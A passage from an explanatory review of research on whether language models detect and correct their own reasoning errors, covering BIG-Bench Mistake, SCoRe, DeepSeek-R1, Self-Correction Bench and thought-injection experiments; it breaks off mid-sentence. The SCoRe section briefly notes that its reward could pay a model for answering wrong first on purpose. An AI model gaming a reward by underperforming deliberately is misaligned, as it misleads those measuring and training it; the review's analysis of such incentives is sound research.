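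They also found a problem with earlier comparisons. A revision loop calls the model several times, so a baseline should get as many calls. The simplest baseline is self-consistency, which asks the same question repeatedly and takes the most common answer. With nine responses per problem, self-consistency scored 88.2% on GSM8K, while a method in which three copies of the model debated one another scored 83.0%.

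The other problem was weak first prompts. One Self-Refine task asked for text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear. In a replication with GPT-3.5, the first attempts covered 53.0% of the concepts and the revised ones 61.1%. Huang and colleagues then added the missing instruction. Coverage in the first attempts rose to 81.8%, but fell to 75.1% after revision.

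### BIG-Bench Mistake

Huang and colleagues had shown that the whole process failed but had not tested its parts separately. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, split it into finding a mistake and correcting the output. For the first part they built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 reasoning traces written by Google's PaLM 2 model on five tasks:

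- word sorting, which puts a list of words in alphabetical order
- tracking shuffled objects, which follows who holds what through a series of swaps
- logical deduction, which works out the order of several things from clues
- multistep arithmetic
- Dyck languages, which closes a sequence of brackets in the right order

The tasks are artificial, but their mistakes are unambiguous. In one word-sorting trace, the model orders the parts of a list correctly and then leaves out the word "hypochlorite" when it joins them. At least three people checked each trace in the first four tasks and marked the first wrong step. They had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly. A program marked most of the bracket traces.

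Tyen and colleagues chose mostly failures, so 85% of the traces in each of those four tasks end in a wrong answer. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 traces contain a mistake but only 255 end in a wrong answer, so PaLM 2 reached the right answer despite a mistake at least 39 times.

The researchers then asked five models to name the first wrong step in each reasoning trace or say that there was none. They tried showing the whole trace at once, asking for a yes or no on each step, and asking the model to reason about each step before judging it. GPT-4 did best overall, with 53% correct when it judged one step at a time. PaLM 2, which had written the traces, got 25% correct with its best prompt.

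Asking about every step also made the models more likely to report a mistake in a trace that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each extra question is another chance to raise a false alarm. The models were often poor even at the simpler task of telling right answers from wrong ones. Labeling every trace as wrong earns a score of 78 on the paper's measure, a weighted F1 that combines misses and false alarms. GPT-4 beat that score on two of the five tasks when shown whole traces, and on four when it judged each step.

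### Backtracking from the true error

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues gave the system the true location of each mistake. Their procedure depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable token each time, and at temperature 1 it samples from the alternatives. The procedure has four steps:

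1. PaLM 2 writes a trace at temperature 0.
2. The program cuts the trace just before the first wrong step.
3. PaLM 2 writes that step again at temperature 1, with up to eight tries to produce something different from the original.
4. PaLM 2 completes the trace from the new step at temperature 0.

As a comparison, they ran the same procedure from a randomly chosen location. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong. (Right answers were at risk because some of their traces contained mistakes too.)

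| Task | Fixed, true location | Fixed, random location | Broken, true location | Broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Dyck languages | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck in self-correction and that models' ability to correct them was "robust". The evidence for the first claim is good. Models fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many answers when given the true location of the mistake as when given a random one, and they could not find that location themselves.

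The second claim is much weaker. Across all five tasks, PaLM 2 fixed about 26% of its wrong answers when the program was given the exact location of the mistake in each. This probably understates what the model could do, since it had only one attempt and might have made a new mistake later in the trace. But the procedure was easier than ordinary self-correction in one respect, because it deleted the mistake and everything after it, whereas a model revising its own trace still has the mistake in its input.

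Backtracking can correct wrong answers but also spoil right ones, so its benefit depends on starting accuracy too. Using the rates for tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that it would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

Perfect locations are rarely available, so they also simulated imperfect ones. Once the locations were correct about 60 to 70% of the time, backtracking on most tasks fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it broke of the right ones. They also trained a small model to find mistakes and tested it each time on a task left out of its training. It found mistakes more accurately than a prompted PaLM 2, a much larger model, on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, well short of what backtracking needed.

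### The 2024 survey

By 2024, some papers had reported that self-correction worked and others that it failed. Kamoi and colleagues explained much of the conflict by sorting experiments by what information the reviser had and how good the first attempt was. They called an experiment unrealistic if it used correct answers that a real user wouldn't have, and unfair if the first attempt was weaker than it could easily have been. In some Self-Refine tasks, for instance, the examples in the first prompt did not match the task, while those in the revision prompts did.

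After setting such cases aside, they found no major work that showed a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. A model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name as a separate, simpler question. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, it can check a proposed expression by calculating it.

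Self-correction did work with reliable outside help, such as a program that runs the model's code or a search engine that looks up its claims. It also worked after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), although many fine-tuning methods needed more than 100,000 examples. A brief note added later to the survey mentions the arrival of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

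In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues agreed with Tyen and colleagues that the bottleneck was producing reliable feedback, because models could generally improve their answers once they had it. That argument doesn't fully separate detection from repair. A failed test may show only that something is wrong, but an error message often describes the fault and a search result may contain the right answer. Feedback like that helps a model repair a mistake as well as detect it. Kamoi and colleagues recommend that researchers measure the quality of feedback directly, for example by how accurately it detects errors, as well as the quality of the final answer.

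### BIG-Bench Mistake in 2026

Models have since become much better at locating mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested newer models on BIG-Bench Mistake before its main experiments, which disrupt a model's own reasoning. The table compares the paper's scores for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with two sets of scores for GPT-4. The whole-trace GPT-4 scores are von Recum and colleagues' baseline. The other GPT-4 column gives its best score on each task under any of the three prompts Tyen and colleagues tried.

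| Task | GPT-4, whole trace (%) | GPT-4, best prompt (%) | o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35 | 44 | 64 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62 | 91 | 92 |
| Logical deduction | 41 | 68 | 83 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44 | 44 | 91 |
| Dyck languages | 17 | 44 | 89 |

The baseline understates GPT-4's ability. With its best prompt, GPT-4 nearly matched o3 on object tracking. On arithmetic and brackets, o3 was correct about twice as often as GPT-4 whichever prompt GPT-4 was given, even though o3's prompt had no worked examples and GPT-4's had three. So the claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors is out of date for these tasks.

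Reasoning training probably does not fully explain the improvement that Von Recum and colleagues attribute to it. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a newer model that does not write a long trace before answering, scored 76% on arithmetic and 83% on tracking objects, though only 3% on word sorting. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model, scored 25% on logical deduction, below GPT-4. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also report in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that models without long-reasoning training may correct themselves better than the earlier literature suggested.

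The rerun tested only half of the original claim. The newer models had to find mistakes in traces PaLM 2 had written, but they didn't have to fix them. A model could do well on this test and still miss the mistakes it tends to make itself.

### Detection and correction in three older models

Li tested whether three older models could detect and correct their own mistakes on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Each model saw its wrong solutions again under several conditions. In one, the model only had to say whether the solution was correct. In another, it had to check the solution and correct any errors, and a third added a hint about where the error was. The last repeated checking and solving for up to three rounds.

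| Model | Wrong answers | Flagged | Fixed, no hint | Fixed, with hint | Fixed, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its errors and fixed 27%, so repair looks like the weak step for this model. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 15 errors and fixed 43, at least 28 of which it had not flagged. Li concludes that detection and correction are largely independent.

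The GPT-3.5 result is hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong answers. Without knowing how many right answers GPT-3.5 also flagged, we can't tell whether it was good at spotting mistakes or flagged most answers regardless of whether they were right. Claude may likewise have had a strong bias towards approving answers rather than poor sensitivity to mistakes. Three models are also too few to establish that two abilities are independent.

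Li's other main finding is that the strongest model, DeepSeek, was the worst at correcting itself, which Li attributes to its few remaining errors being deeper. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed 5. The 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. Failures of setup or logic made up 77% of DeepSeek's errors, while 62% of GPT-3.5's were slips in calculation. This is consistent with Li's explanation, but each model classified its own errors, and a model that misunderstands a problem may well misjudge what went wrong.

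The hints came from the models too. They lowered the repair rate for GPT-3.5 and Claude and may often have pointed to the wrong step, so this doesn't contradict the gains that Tyen and colleagues got from true locations. (Li's text says that hints hurt all three models, but the paper's own results show DeepSeek improving from 5 repairs to 8.)

The high multi-round scores need the most caution. Li defines them as the best repair rate reached in any round, but a user without the correct answers would not know which round to stop at. Li also ran this condition only on wrong answers, so the scores don't account for any right answers that three rounds of checking would have made wrong.

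### Locating errors in structured reasoning

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent separation of the three abilities. They call the success of Tyen's backtracking "perhaps unsurprising", since continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities needed to solve the original problem. They wanted to know whether a model could find where to restart by itself.

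In Samanta and colleagues' method, the model writes its solution as numbered steps that each do one thing. If the answer is wrong, the model names the first faulty step, and a program discards that step and everything after it. The model then continues from the remaining steps, for up to ten rounds. The researchers tested eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning.

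When models learned from an answer key which of their answers were wrong, but not where the mistakes were, accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points. Three of the six tests were multiple choice, where a model can find the right answer by eliminating options one by one. On AIME, a mathematics competition that isn't multiple choice, accuracy still rose by 7 to 27 points.

The models could often find a good place to restart. Samanta and colleagues used the combined judgement of three Claude models as the true location of each error. Depending on the model, 36 to 90% of restarts came at or before that point, so the model continued from text with no mistake in it. These restarts led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as the others. That ratio may exaggerate the value of locating the error, because easier problems are probably both easier to diagnose and easier to solve on a second attempt.

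Numbered steps helped partly because the model could identify an error by its step number. Without them, it had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text, and about 27% of those attempts gave the program no usable location, compared with under 1% with step numbers. Where both methods worked, numbered steps modestly reduced how often models with at least 14 billion parameters chose a point after the true error, from 30% to 25%.

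Most of the gain disappeared without the answer key. When the six Llama and Qwen models had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +3.9 points. Across all eight models, the first check flagged 59% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones. Samanta and colleagues conclude that self-verification remains the bottleneck. That is a fair reading for these six models, and it narrows the 2023 claim, because they could often find a mistake once they knew an answer was wrong but could not reliably tell whether it was wrong.

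The two remaining models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, gained 16 and 22 points without the key. The larger one flagged 85% of its wrong answers and only 4% of its right ones. Its AIME score rose from 28% to 83% without the key, although it had reached only 59% with the key in the earlier experiment.

A model should not do better without the answer key, so something else must have changed. In the version without the key, the model's notes from checking went into the prompt for its next attempt. Those checks averaged about 10,000 tokens per problem, while its first answers averaged about 530. Samanta and colleagues had switched off the model's usual private reasoning for those first answers, so it probably solved many of the problems properly for the first time while checking. Luo's strongest students found errors in much the same way, by working out the right answer first.

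## Training models to correct their mistakes, 2024 to 2026

Early self-correction methods prompted models to correct their mistakes, which they had rarely been trained to do. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token of an example solution from the tokens before it. If every example is correct, the model only learns to continue from correct text. When it later makes a mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text that was not in its training data.

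In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compare this with a self-driving system that Goff and colleagues trained to imitate correct driving. On a real road, small errors added up until the car straddled the edge of its lane, and the system had little guidance on how to return. Goff and colleagues reduced the problem by simulating views from a displaced camera and training the system to steer back.

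Ordinary chatbot training data have a similar gap. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in several training sets. The median example had none in five sets of ordinary instructions and conversations, compared with 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. The count is crude, because "but" often has nothing to do with a mistake and reasoning traces are much longer, but the difference is very large.

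### SCoRe

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called SCoRe that gives a model practice correcting its own mistakes. The model attempts a problem, then reads an instruction saying that there might be an error and asking it to correct any it finds. It isn't told whether its attempt was wrong. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. Its first attempt multiplied the numbers to get 192 but gave a remainder of 1. Its second replaced the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder when divided by 7, and correctly got 3.

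Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on examples that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had generated. One version, STaR, trained the model on its successful corrections. Another, Pair-SFT, paired its wrong solutions with right ones. The table compares them with SCoRe, and all figures are percentages of 500 competition mathematics problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
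|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning failed in two ways. The first was distribution shift: the mistakes in the training data differed from those the model made after training. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old solutions but worse at correcting its new ones. The second was collapse, in which the model learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues added examples in which both attempts were right, the Pair-SFT model stopped correcting wrong answers and also stopped changing right answers to wrong ones.

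Reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift because the model generates new attempts as it changes, so it always practises on its current mistakes (on-policy errors). But reinforcement learning alone doesn't prevent collapse, because a model can score just as well on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it as by learning to correct a wrong one.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, and penalises the model for letting its first attempts drift from those of the original model. This teaches it to make the second attempt differ from the first. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

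$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

With an invented $\alpha$ of 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and spoiling a right answer earns −1. Repeating the first answer never earns a bonus. (By this arithmetic, the model could earn more by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. First attempts on the mathematics problems became more accurate, so this probably didn't happen there.)

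Kumar and colleagues report that the model's second attempts were 11.2 points less accurate than its first attempts before SCoRe training and 4.4 points more accurate afterward, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The 1.2 points understate the improvement in repair, because the trained model made fewer mistakes on its first attempts and so had fewer to fix. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10% before training. A stricter threshold for flagging errors would alone have reduced both kinds of change, so the model must also have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones or at repairing the wrong ones.

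Repair contributed more in programming. After Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, its gain on the second attempt rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points, and about 7 of the extra 9 points came from fixing more wrong programs. The programming tests also give the clearest evidence for on-policy training. A model trained with Pair-SFT did almost as well as one trained with SCoRe at repairing another model's programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but it made its own programs worse on the second attempt.

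SCoRe also beat self-consistency, the baseline that Huang and colleagues had proposed. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions as second attempts raised it by 10.5. The evidence for the individual parts of the method is weaker. Removing the improvement bonus reduced the gain on the second attempt from 4.4 points to 2.6, a difference of nine problems.

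### Backtracking under reinforcement learning

SCoRe explicitly rewards improvement between two attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simpler reward in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its R1-Zero model wrote one long reasoning trace per attempt, and DeepSeek rewarded it for a correct final answer and the right format, but not for the steps in between.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions. The training then compared each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

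$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If all 16 solutions have the right format and 4 are correct, the correct ones score +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes every token of a high-scoring solution more likely, including any passage in which the model flagged a step as possibly wrong and redid it. If solutions with such passages are correct more often, backtracking becomes more common even though no one told the model to do it.

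During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer. Reflective words became five to seven times as common, and the use of "wait" rose sharply after about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". It had also doubled the maximum solution length at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the late rise in "wait".

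Later work challenged the idea that reinforcement learning created this behaviour. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the model that DeepSeek had trained to make R1-Zero and found that it already wrote "wait" and checked its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found signs of reflection even earlier, during the initial training on large amounts of text. A model could sometimes recognise its mistake when researchers added "Wait," after its own incorrect reasoning.

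Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning began from a model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18. By contrast, 13 of 14 such models began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. In OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens during a middle stage of training that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 12.7.

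A model usually learns the word "wait" from its training data, and reinforcement learning can make it more common. The 17 models that improved without "wait" may have made fewer mistakes or recovered from them silently. Kou and colleagues checked whether other phrases, such as "hold on", had replaced it and found none that had.

They also tested whether "wait" signals a real error by having models continue from correct steps and from the same steps with one arithmetic error. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made "wait" and similar words distinguish the two cases better, but also appear more readily after correct steps. One solution used "wait" 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

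Reinforcement learning can also produce correct answers after a model has learned from bad examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on grade-school problems with planted errors. When every example was corrupted, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 44% to 14%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 60%, the same as with correct examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly taught the model the form of a solution. They measured final accuracy, which doesn't distinguish learning to correct mistakes from learning to avoid them.

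### Self-Correction Bench

When a model leaves a mistake uncorrected, it may lack the knowledge to fix it, or have the knowledge but fail to use it. Tsui separated these possibilities by placing the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's reply. In the first case, a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds, "The answer is 3." In the second, the user asks only the question, and the researcher starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. If the model can correct the error in the user's message but not the same error in its own reply, the failure can't be due to a lack of arithmetic knowledge.

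Tsui measured the gap as a blind spot:

$$1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own reply}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer in 97.4% of grade-school problems when the user supplied the faulty solution, but in 65.5% when it appeared in Claude's own reply. This relative drop of about 33% is called the blind spot. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The figure is relative to how often the models corrected errors supplied by a user, so it is not the share of all errors they failed to correct.

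Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 14 models answered correctly.

| Type of error | User's message | Own reply | Own reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| Planted error in a grade-school solution | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Real error from another model's solution | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

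Tsui concludes that the models had the ability to correct these errors but did not use it. The evidence for this is strong, because the word "Wait" gives no information about what the mistake is or how to fix it. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 57% on errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised its average to 90%, almost the same as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

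A further experiment supports a link to training data. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of them from outside mathematics, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On grade-school mathematics, the model corrected 36% of the errors in its own replies, up from 2%. It probably didn't learn the arithmetic from so few traces, mostly on other subjects.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models by comparing each model's internal activations for the same error in the two positions. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's message raised Llama's correction rate on the grade-school problems from 2% to as much as 31%. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works in another way.

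Moving an error from the model's output to the user's message changes more than who appears to have written it. The model also gets a new turn in which to comment, whereas a model that has just written "The answer is 3" appears to have finished. Tsui notes that the experiment can't separate these effects. The three datasets also contain only mistakes, so they can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

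The larger limitation is that the models had not made most of these mistakes themselves. Tsui also took errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of these errors, which Tsui treats as a lower bound on the share they could have caught. They may not have known how to fix many of the rest, so lack of activation probably explains less of the failure on real mistakes than on planted ones.

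### Synthetic errors and on-policy errors

Wu and colleagues tested whether practice on planted errors teaches a model to correct its own. They used three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and two tasks with steps that a program can check. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in which there was always an empty cell with only one possible number.

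For each task, they trained one version of each model on clean solutions and another on a mixture, in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors. Each error came with an announcement and a correction:

> Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252.
> Ah! I made a mistake.
> Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252.

Ordinary training on such text would also teach the model to write the wrong sum. Wu and colleagues prevented this with a masked loss. The loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and it rises when the model gives a low probability to the tokens in the example. If $E$ is the set of tokens in planted errors, the masked loss is

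$$L = -\sum_{t \notin E} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x).$$

The model still reads the wrong step, but training only rewards it for predicting the announcement, the correction and the other correct steps.

On multiplication, accuracy rose by less than 5 points over clean training. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but did not rise for Gemma.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues tested the trained models on two kinds of error. Synthetic errors came from the same program that had planted errors in the training data. On-policy errors came from the version trained on clean solutions, which is closely related to the tested model but not identical to it. They cut each solution off just after its first error and let the model continue. Recognition meant writing "Ah! I made a mistake" in the next step, and correction meant following that with a correct step.

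| Model and task | Measure | Synthetic errors (%) | On-policy errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99 | 40 |

Qwen hardly ever recognised on-policy errors in Sudoku. In multiplication, it recognised most of them but corrected only about half of those it recognised. For 38% of all on-policy errors, it wrote that it had made a mistake but then failed to write the correct step.

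Qwen sometimes repeated the original mistake, like the first pencil solution at the start of this report. Wu and colleagues found this in 25% of the cases where Qwen failed to correct an on-policy multiplication error. Elsewhere they write that a model that recognised a mistake but didn't correct it almost always repeated it, which is hard to reconcile with the 25%. More random sampling did not significantly change Qwen's results.

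The planted errors resembled the real ones. Wu and colleagues collected 100 real multiplication errors from each model and had their program generate 10,000 errors for each step. At least 95% of the real errors appeared verbatim among the generated ones. The researchers therefore argue that covering the right kinds of error isn't enough, because a model's own errors depend on the context in which it makes them.

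A likely explanation is that planted errors usually fall on steps the model would have got right. The model can spot such an error because its own prediction disagrees with the written step, and can correct it by writing that prediction. When the model made the mistake itself, its prediction often agrees with the mistake. In Fleming and Daw's model of human confidence, an evaluation also catches fewer errors the more noise it shares with the original decision. Qwen's 78% recognition rate on multiplication suggests that its evaluation was partly separate. Wu and colleagues speculate that the model may have learned one process for calculating a step and another for checking it, without learning to use the check to change the calculation.

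On-policy errors are probably harder to fix, whatever the training, because they occur at steps where the model is weak, while planted errors occur at random steps. Some of the fall from 99% to 40% may reflect this difference in difficulty rather than a failure to generalise from synthetic errors. Wu and colleagues did not count false alarms, so a recognition rate of 100% doesn't show that the model could tell wrong steps from right ones. Larger models might generalise better.

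The study doesn't contradict Tsui's success with 5,306 traces, because Tsui measured the improvement on errors that the model had not made.

### Supervised training on a model's own failures

Models can also be trained on their own mistakes without reinforcement learning. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a reasoning model's failed solutions, cut each one halfway, and sampled five new continuations. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer and trained the model on them, masking the loss on the failed half. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 30.0% to 37.5%, compared with 34.7% after training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions.

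The advantage over ordinary training was smaller on the other six tests, between 0.6 and 2.4 points. Its cause is also uncertain. The first half of a failed solution may not contain a mistake, and the method uses only problems that the model sometimes fails, so the advantage may come from harder training examples rather than from practice at correcting mistakes.

A model may fix the right step and still not recover. *Learning from Evolving Errors* (2026), which also trains models on repairs of their own mistakes, gives an example from a counting problem. In its first attempt, the model wrote 190 × 153 as 29,170 instead of 29,070, left out some cases and reduced a fraction incorrectly. On a retry, it fixed the one error flagged in the guidance but gave the same wrong answer. It reached the right answer only after a second round of repair.

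Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, made backtracking an explicit action. Their framework, Pyligent, published in July 2026, works as follows:

1. The model learns from correct solutions, divided into numbered steps.
2. It explores other steps, and a program checks them and marks the branches that fail.
3. The model trains on both kinds of branch. For a failed one, it learns to write a command that names the earlier step to which it should return.
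4. When the trained model later gives this command, the software removes the failed branch from its input and can leave a short note about what went wrong.

The table compares Pyligent with training on correct solutions only.

| Task | Correct solutions only (% solved) | Pyligent (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a hidden network | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65 | 82 |
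| 4 × 4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48 | 66 |
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 29.4 | 50.4 |

The largest gain seems to come from localisation and repair, and from trying again after a failure that the task revealed. Better recognition of mistakes probably contributed little. In the hidden network, the model is shown only the moves available from its current position, so a wrong turn looks fine until it leads to a dead end or a point marked as failure. The model must still choose where to return and which way to go next. With Pyligent, 48% of its returns went to the exact point where it had gone wrong, up from 23%.

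In Sudoku, the model has to decide for itself when a grid has gone wrong, so recognizing mistakes may matter more. But two further experiments suggest that repairing them still limited performance. Leaving a note about the failed branch raised the share of puzzles solved, probably because it stopped the model from repeating the same mistake. Training on failed branches for three rounds instead of one improved Pyligent's choices of where to return but usually reduced the share of puzzles it solved.

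The Blocksworld results give the least support for either explanation. Before training, the model backtracked about 114 times per problem and solved none. Across three runs, the model trained with Pyligent solved nearly 700 problems that the model trained on correct solutions did not, but backtracking helped with only a little over 11% of them. Most of that gain must have come from something else, perhaps the extra valid steps that the model found while exploring.

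## Tests that insert bad reasoning into a model's thinking, 2025 to 2026

A mistake that a model makes by itself is hard to study, because someone first has to find it and decide where it began. In a thought injection, researchers choose the bad reasoning, so they know what is wrong with it and where it starts. If $q$ is the question, $u$ is the reasoning that the model has already written and $v$ is the inserted text, the model produces the rest of the trace $r$ and an answer $a$:

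$$(r, a) \sim M(\cdot \mid q,\, u,\, v).$$

Researchers measure recovery by comparing accuracy with and without $v$. One study that used this method found that reasoning models struggle to recover, while another found that they almost always do. Most of this disagreement comes from the studies' different choices of $u$ and $v$.

### Four kinds of unhelpful thought

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, mainly tested R1-Distill models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces from its larger R1 model. One of their questions describes a polynomial $p$ of degree 5 with $p(n) = n/(n^2-1)$ for $n$ = 2 to 7, and asks for $p(8)$. The right answer is 3/56. They injected four kinds of thought:

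- uninformative thoughts, which contain only filler such as "Let me check that"
- irrelevant thoughts, which work on another question entirely, such as one about photosynthesis
- misdirecting thoughts, which work on a slightly different question, such as finding $p(6)$ for a polynomial of degree 3
- incorrect thoughts, which work on the right question but reach a wrong answer, such as 1/9

The incorrect thoughts came from an R1-Distill model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was too error-prone to include in the tests. Yang and colleagues also made shorter versions of the irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts by keeping only the first 10, 33 or 66% of each. The 2,064 questions came from five datasets: AIME 2024 and MATH-500 (competition mathematics), ARC Challenge (school science), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (programming).

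In the detection test, a model received a question with one of these thoughts and answered yes or no about a specific flaw. For an irrelevant thought, the model judged whether the thought answered the given question or a different one. The larger models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly. Accuracy was lower for misdirecting thoughts and lowest for incorrect ones.

The recovery test placed the same thoughts at the very start of the model's own trace. Without them, every model averaged more than 70% accuracy across the datasets. All four kinds of thought lowered accuracy, and the worst-affected model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that the ability to identify an unhelpful thought does not transfer to recovering from it.

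Larger models did worse than smaller ones when short irrelevant thoughts were inserted into their reasoning. When the inserted thought was cut to 10% of its length, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern, which weakened as the thoughts got longer. In a separate safety test, the smallest model in each family was also the least likely to give harmful answers.

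Yang and colleagues tried two ways of encouraging the models to re-check their reasoning. Telling the models that earlier thoughts might contain mistakes, and asking them to look for those mistakes, changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points. Ending the injected thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, and by 2 to 13 points for the others. Even so, accuracy on the first two kinds reached at most about half of its normal level.

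They also read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model on short irrelevant thoughts. In 28 of them, the model continued with the wrong topic. It re-checked something at least once in 29 of the 30, but it checked steps within the irrelevant reasoning, not whether it was answering the right question.

### Prompted detection and unprompted recovery

The prompt in the detection test names the flaw to look for, but in the recovery test the model must notice the flaw without that help and then recover from it. A model could therefore fail the recovery test because it never checks whether it is answering the right question, even if it would recover easily after noticing that it isn't.

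The cases that Yang and colleagues read support this explanation. They also examined 30 successes of the same model. In 16, it noticed in its trace that it had drifted from the question, in 9 it returned to the question only when writing its final response, and in 5 it was right by luck. Of the 30 failures, only 2 were cases in which it had returned to the question and then made a mistake. If $p$ is the model's accuracy after these injections, the share of returns that ended in a right answer is roughly

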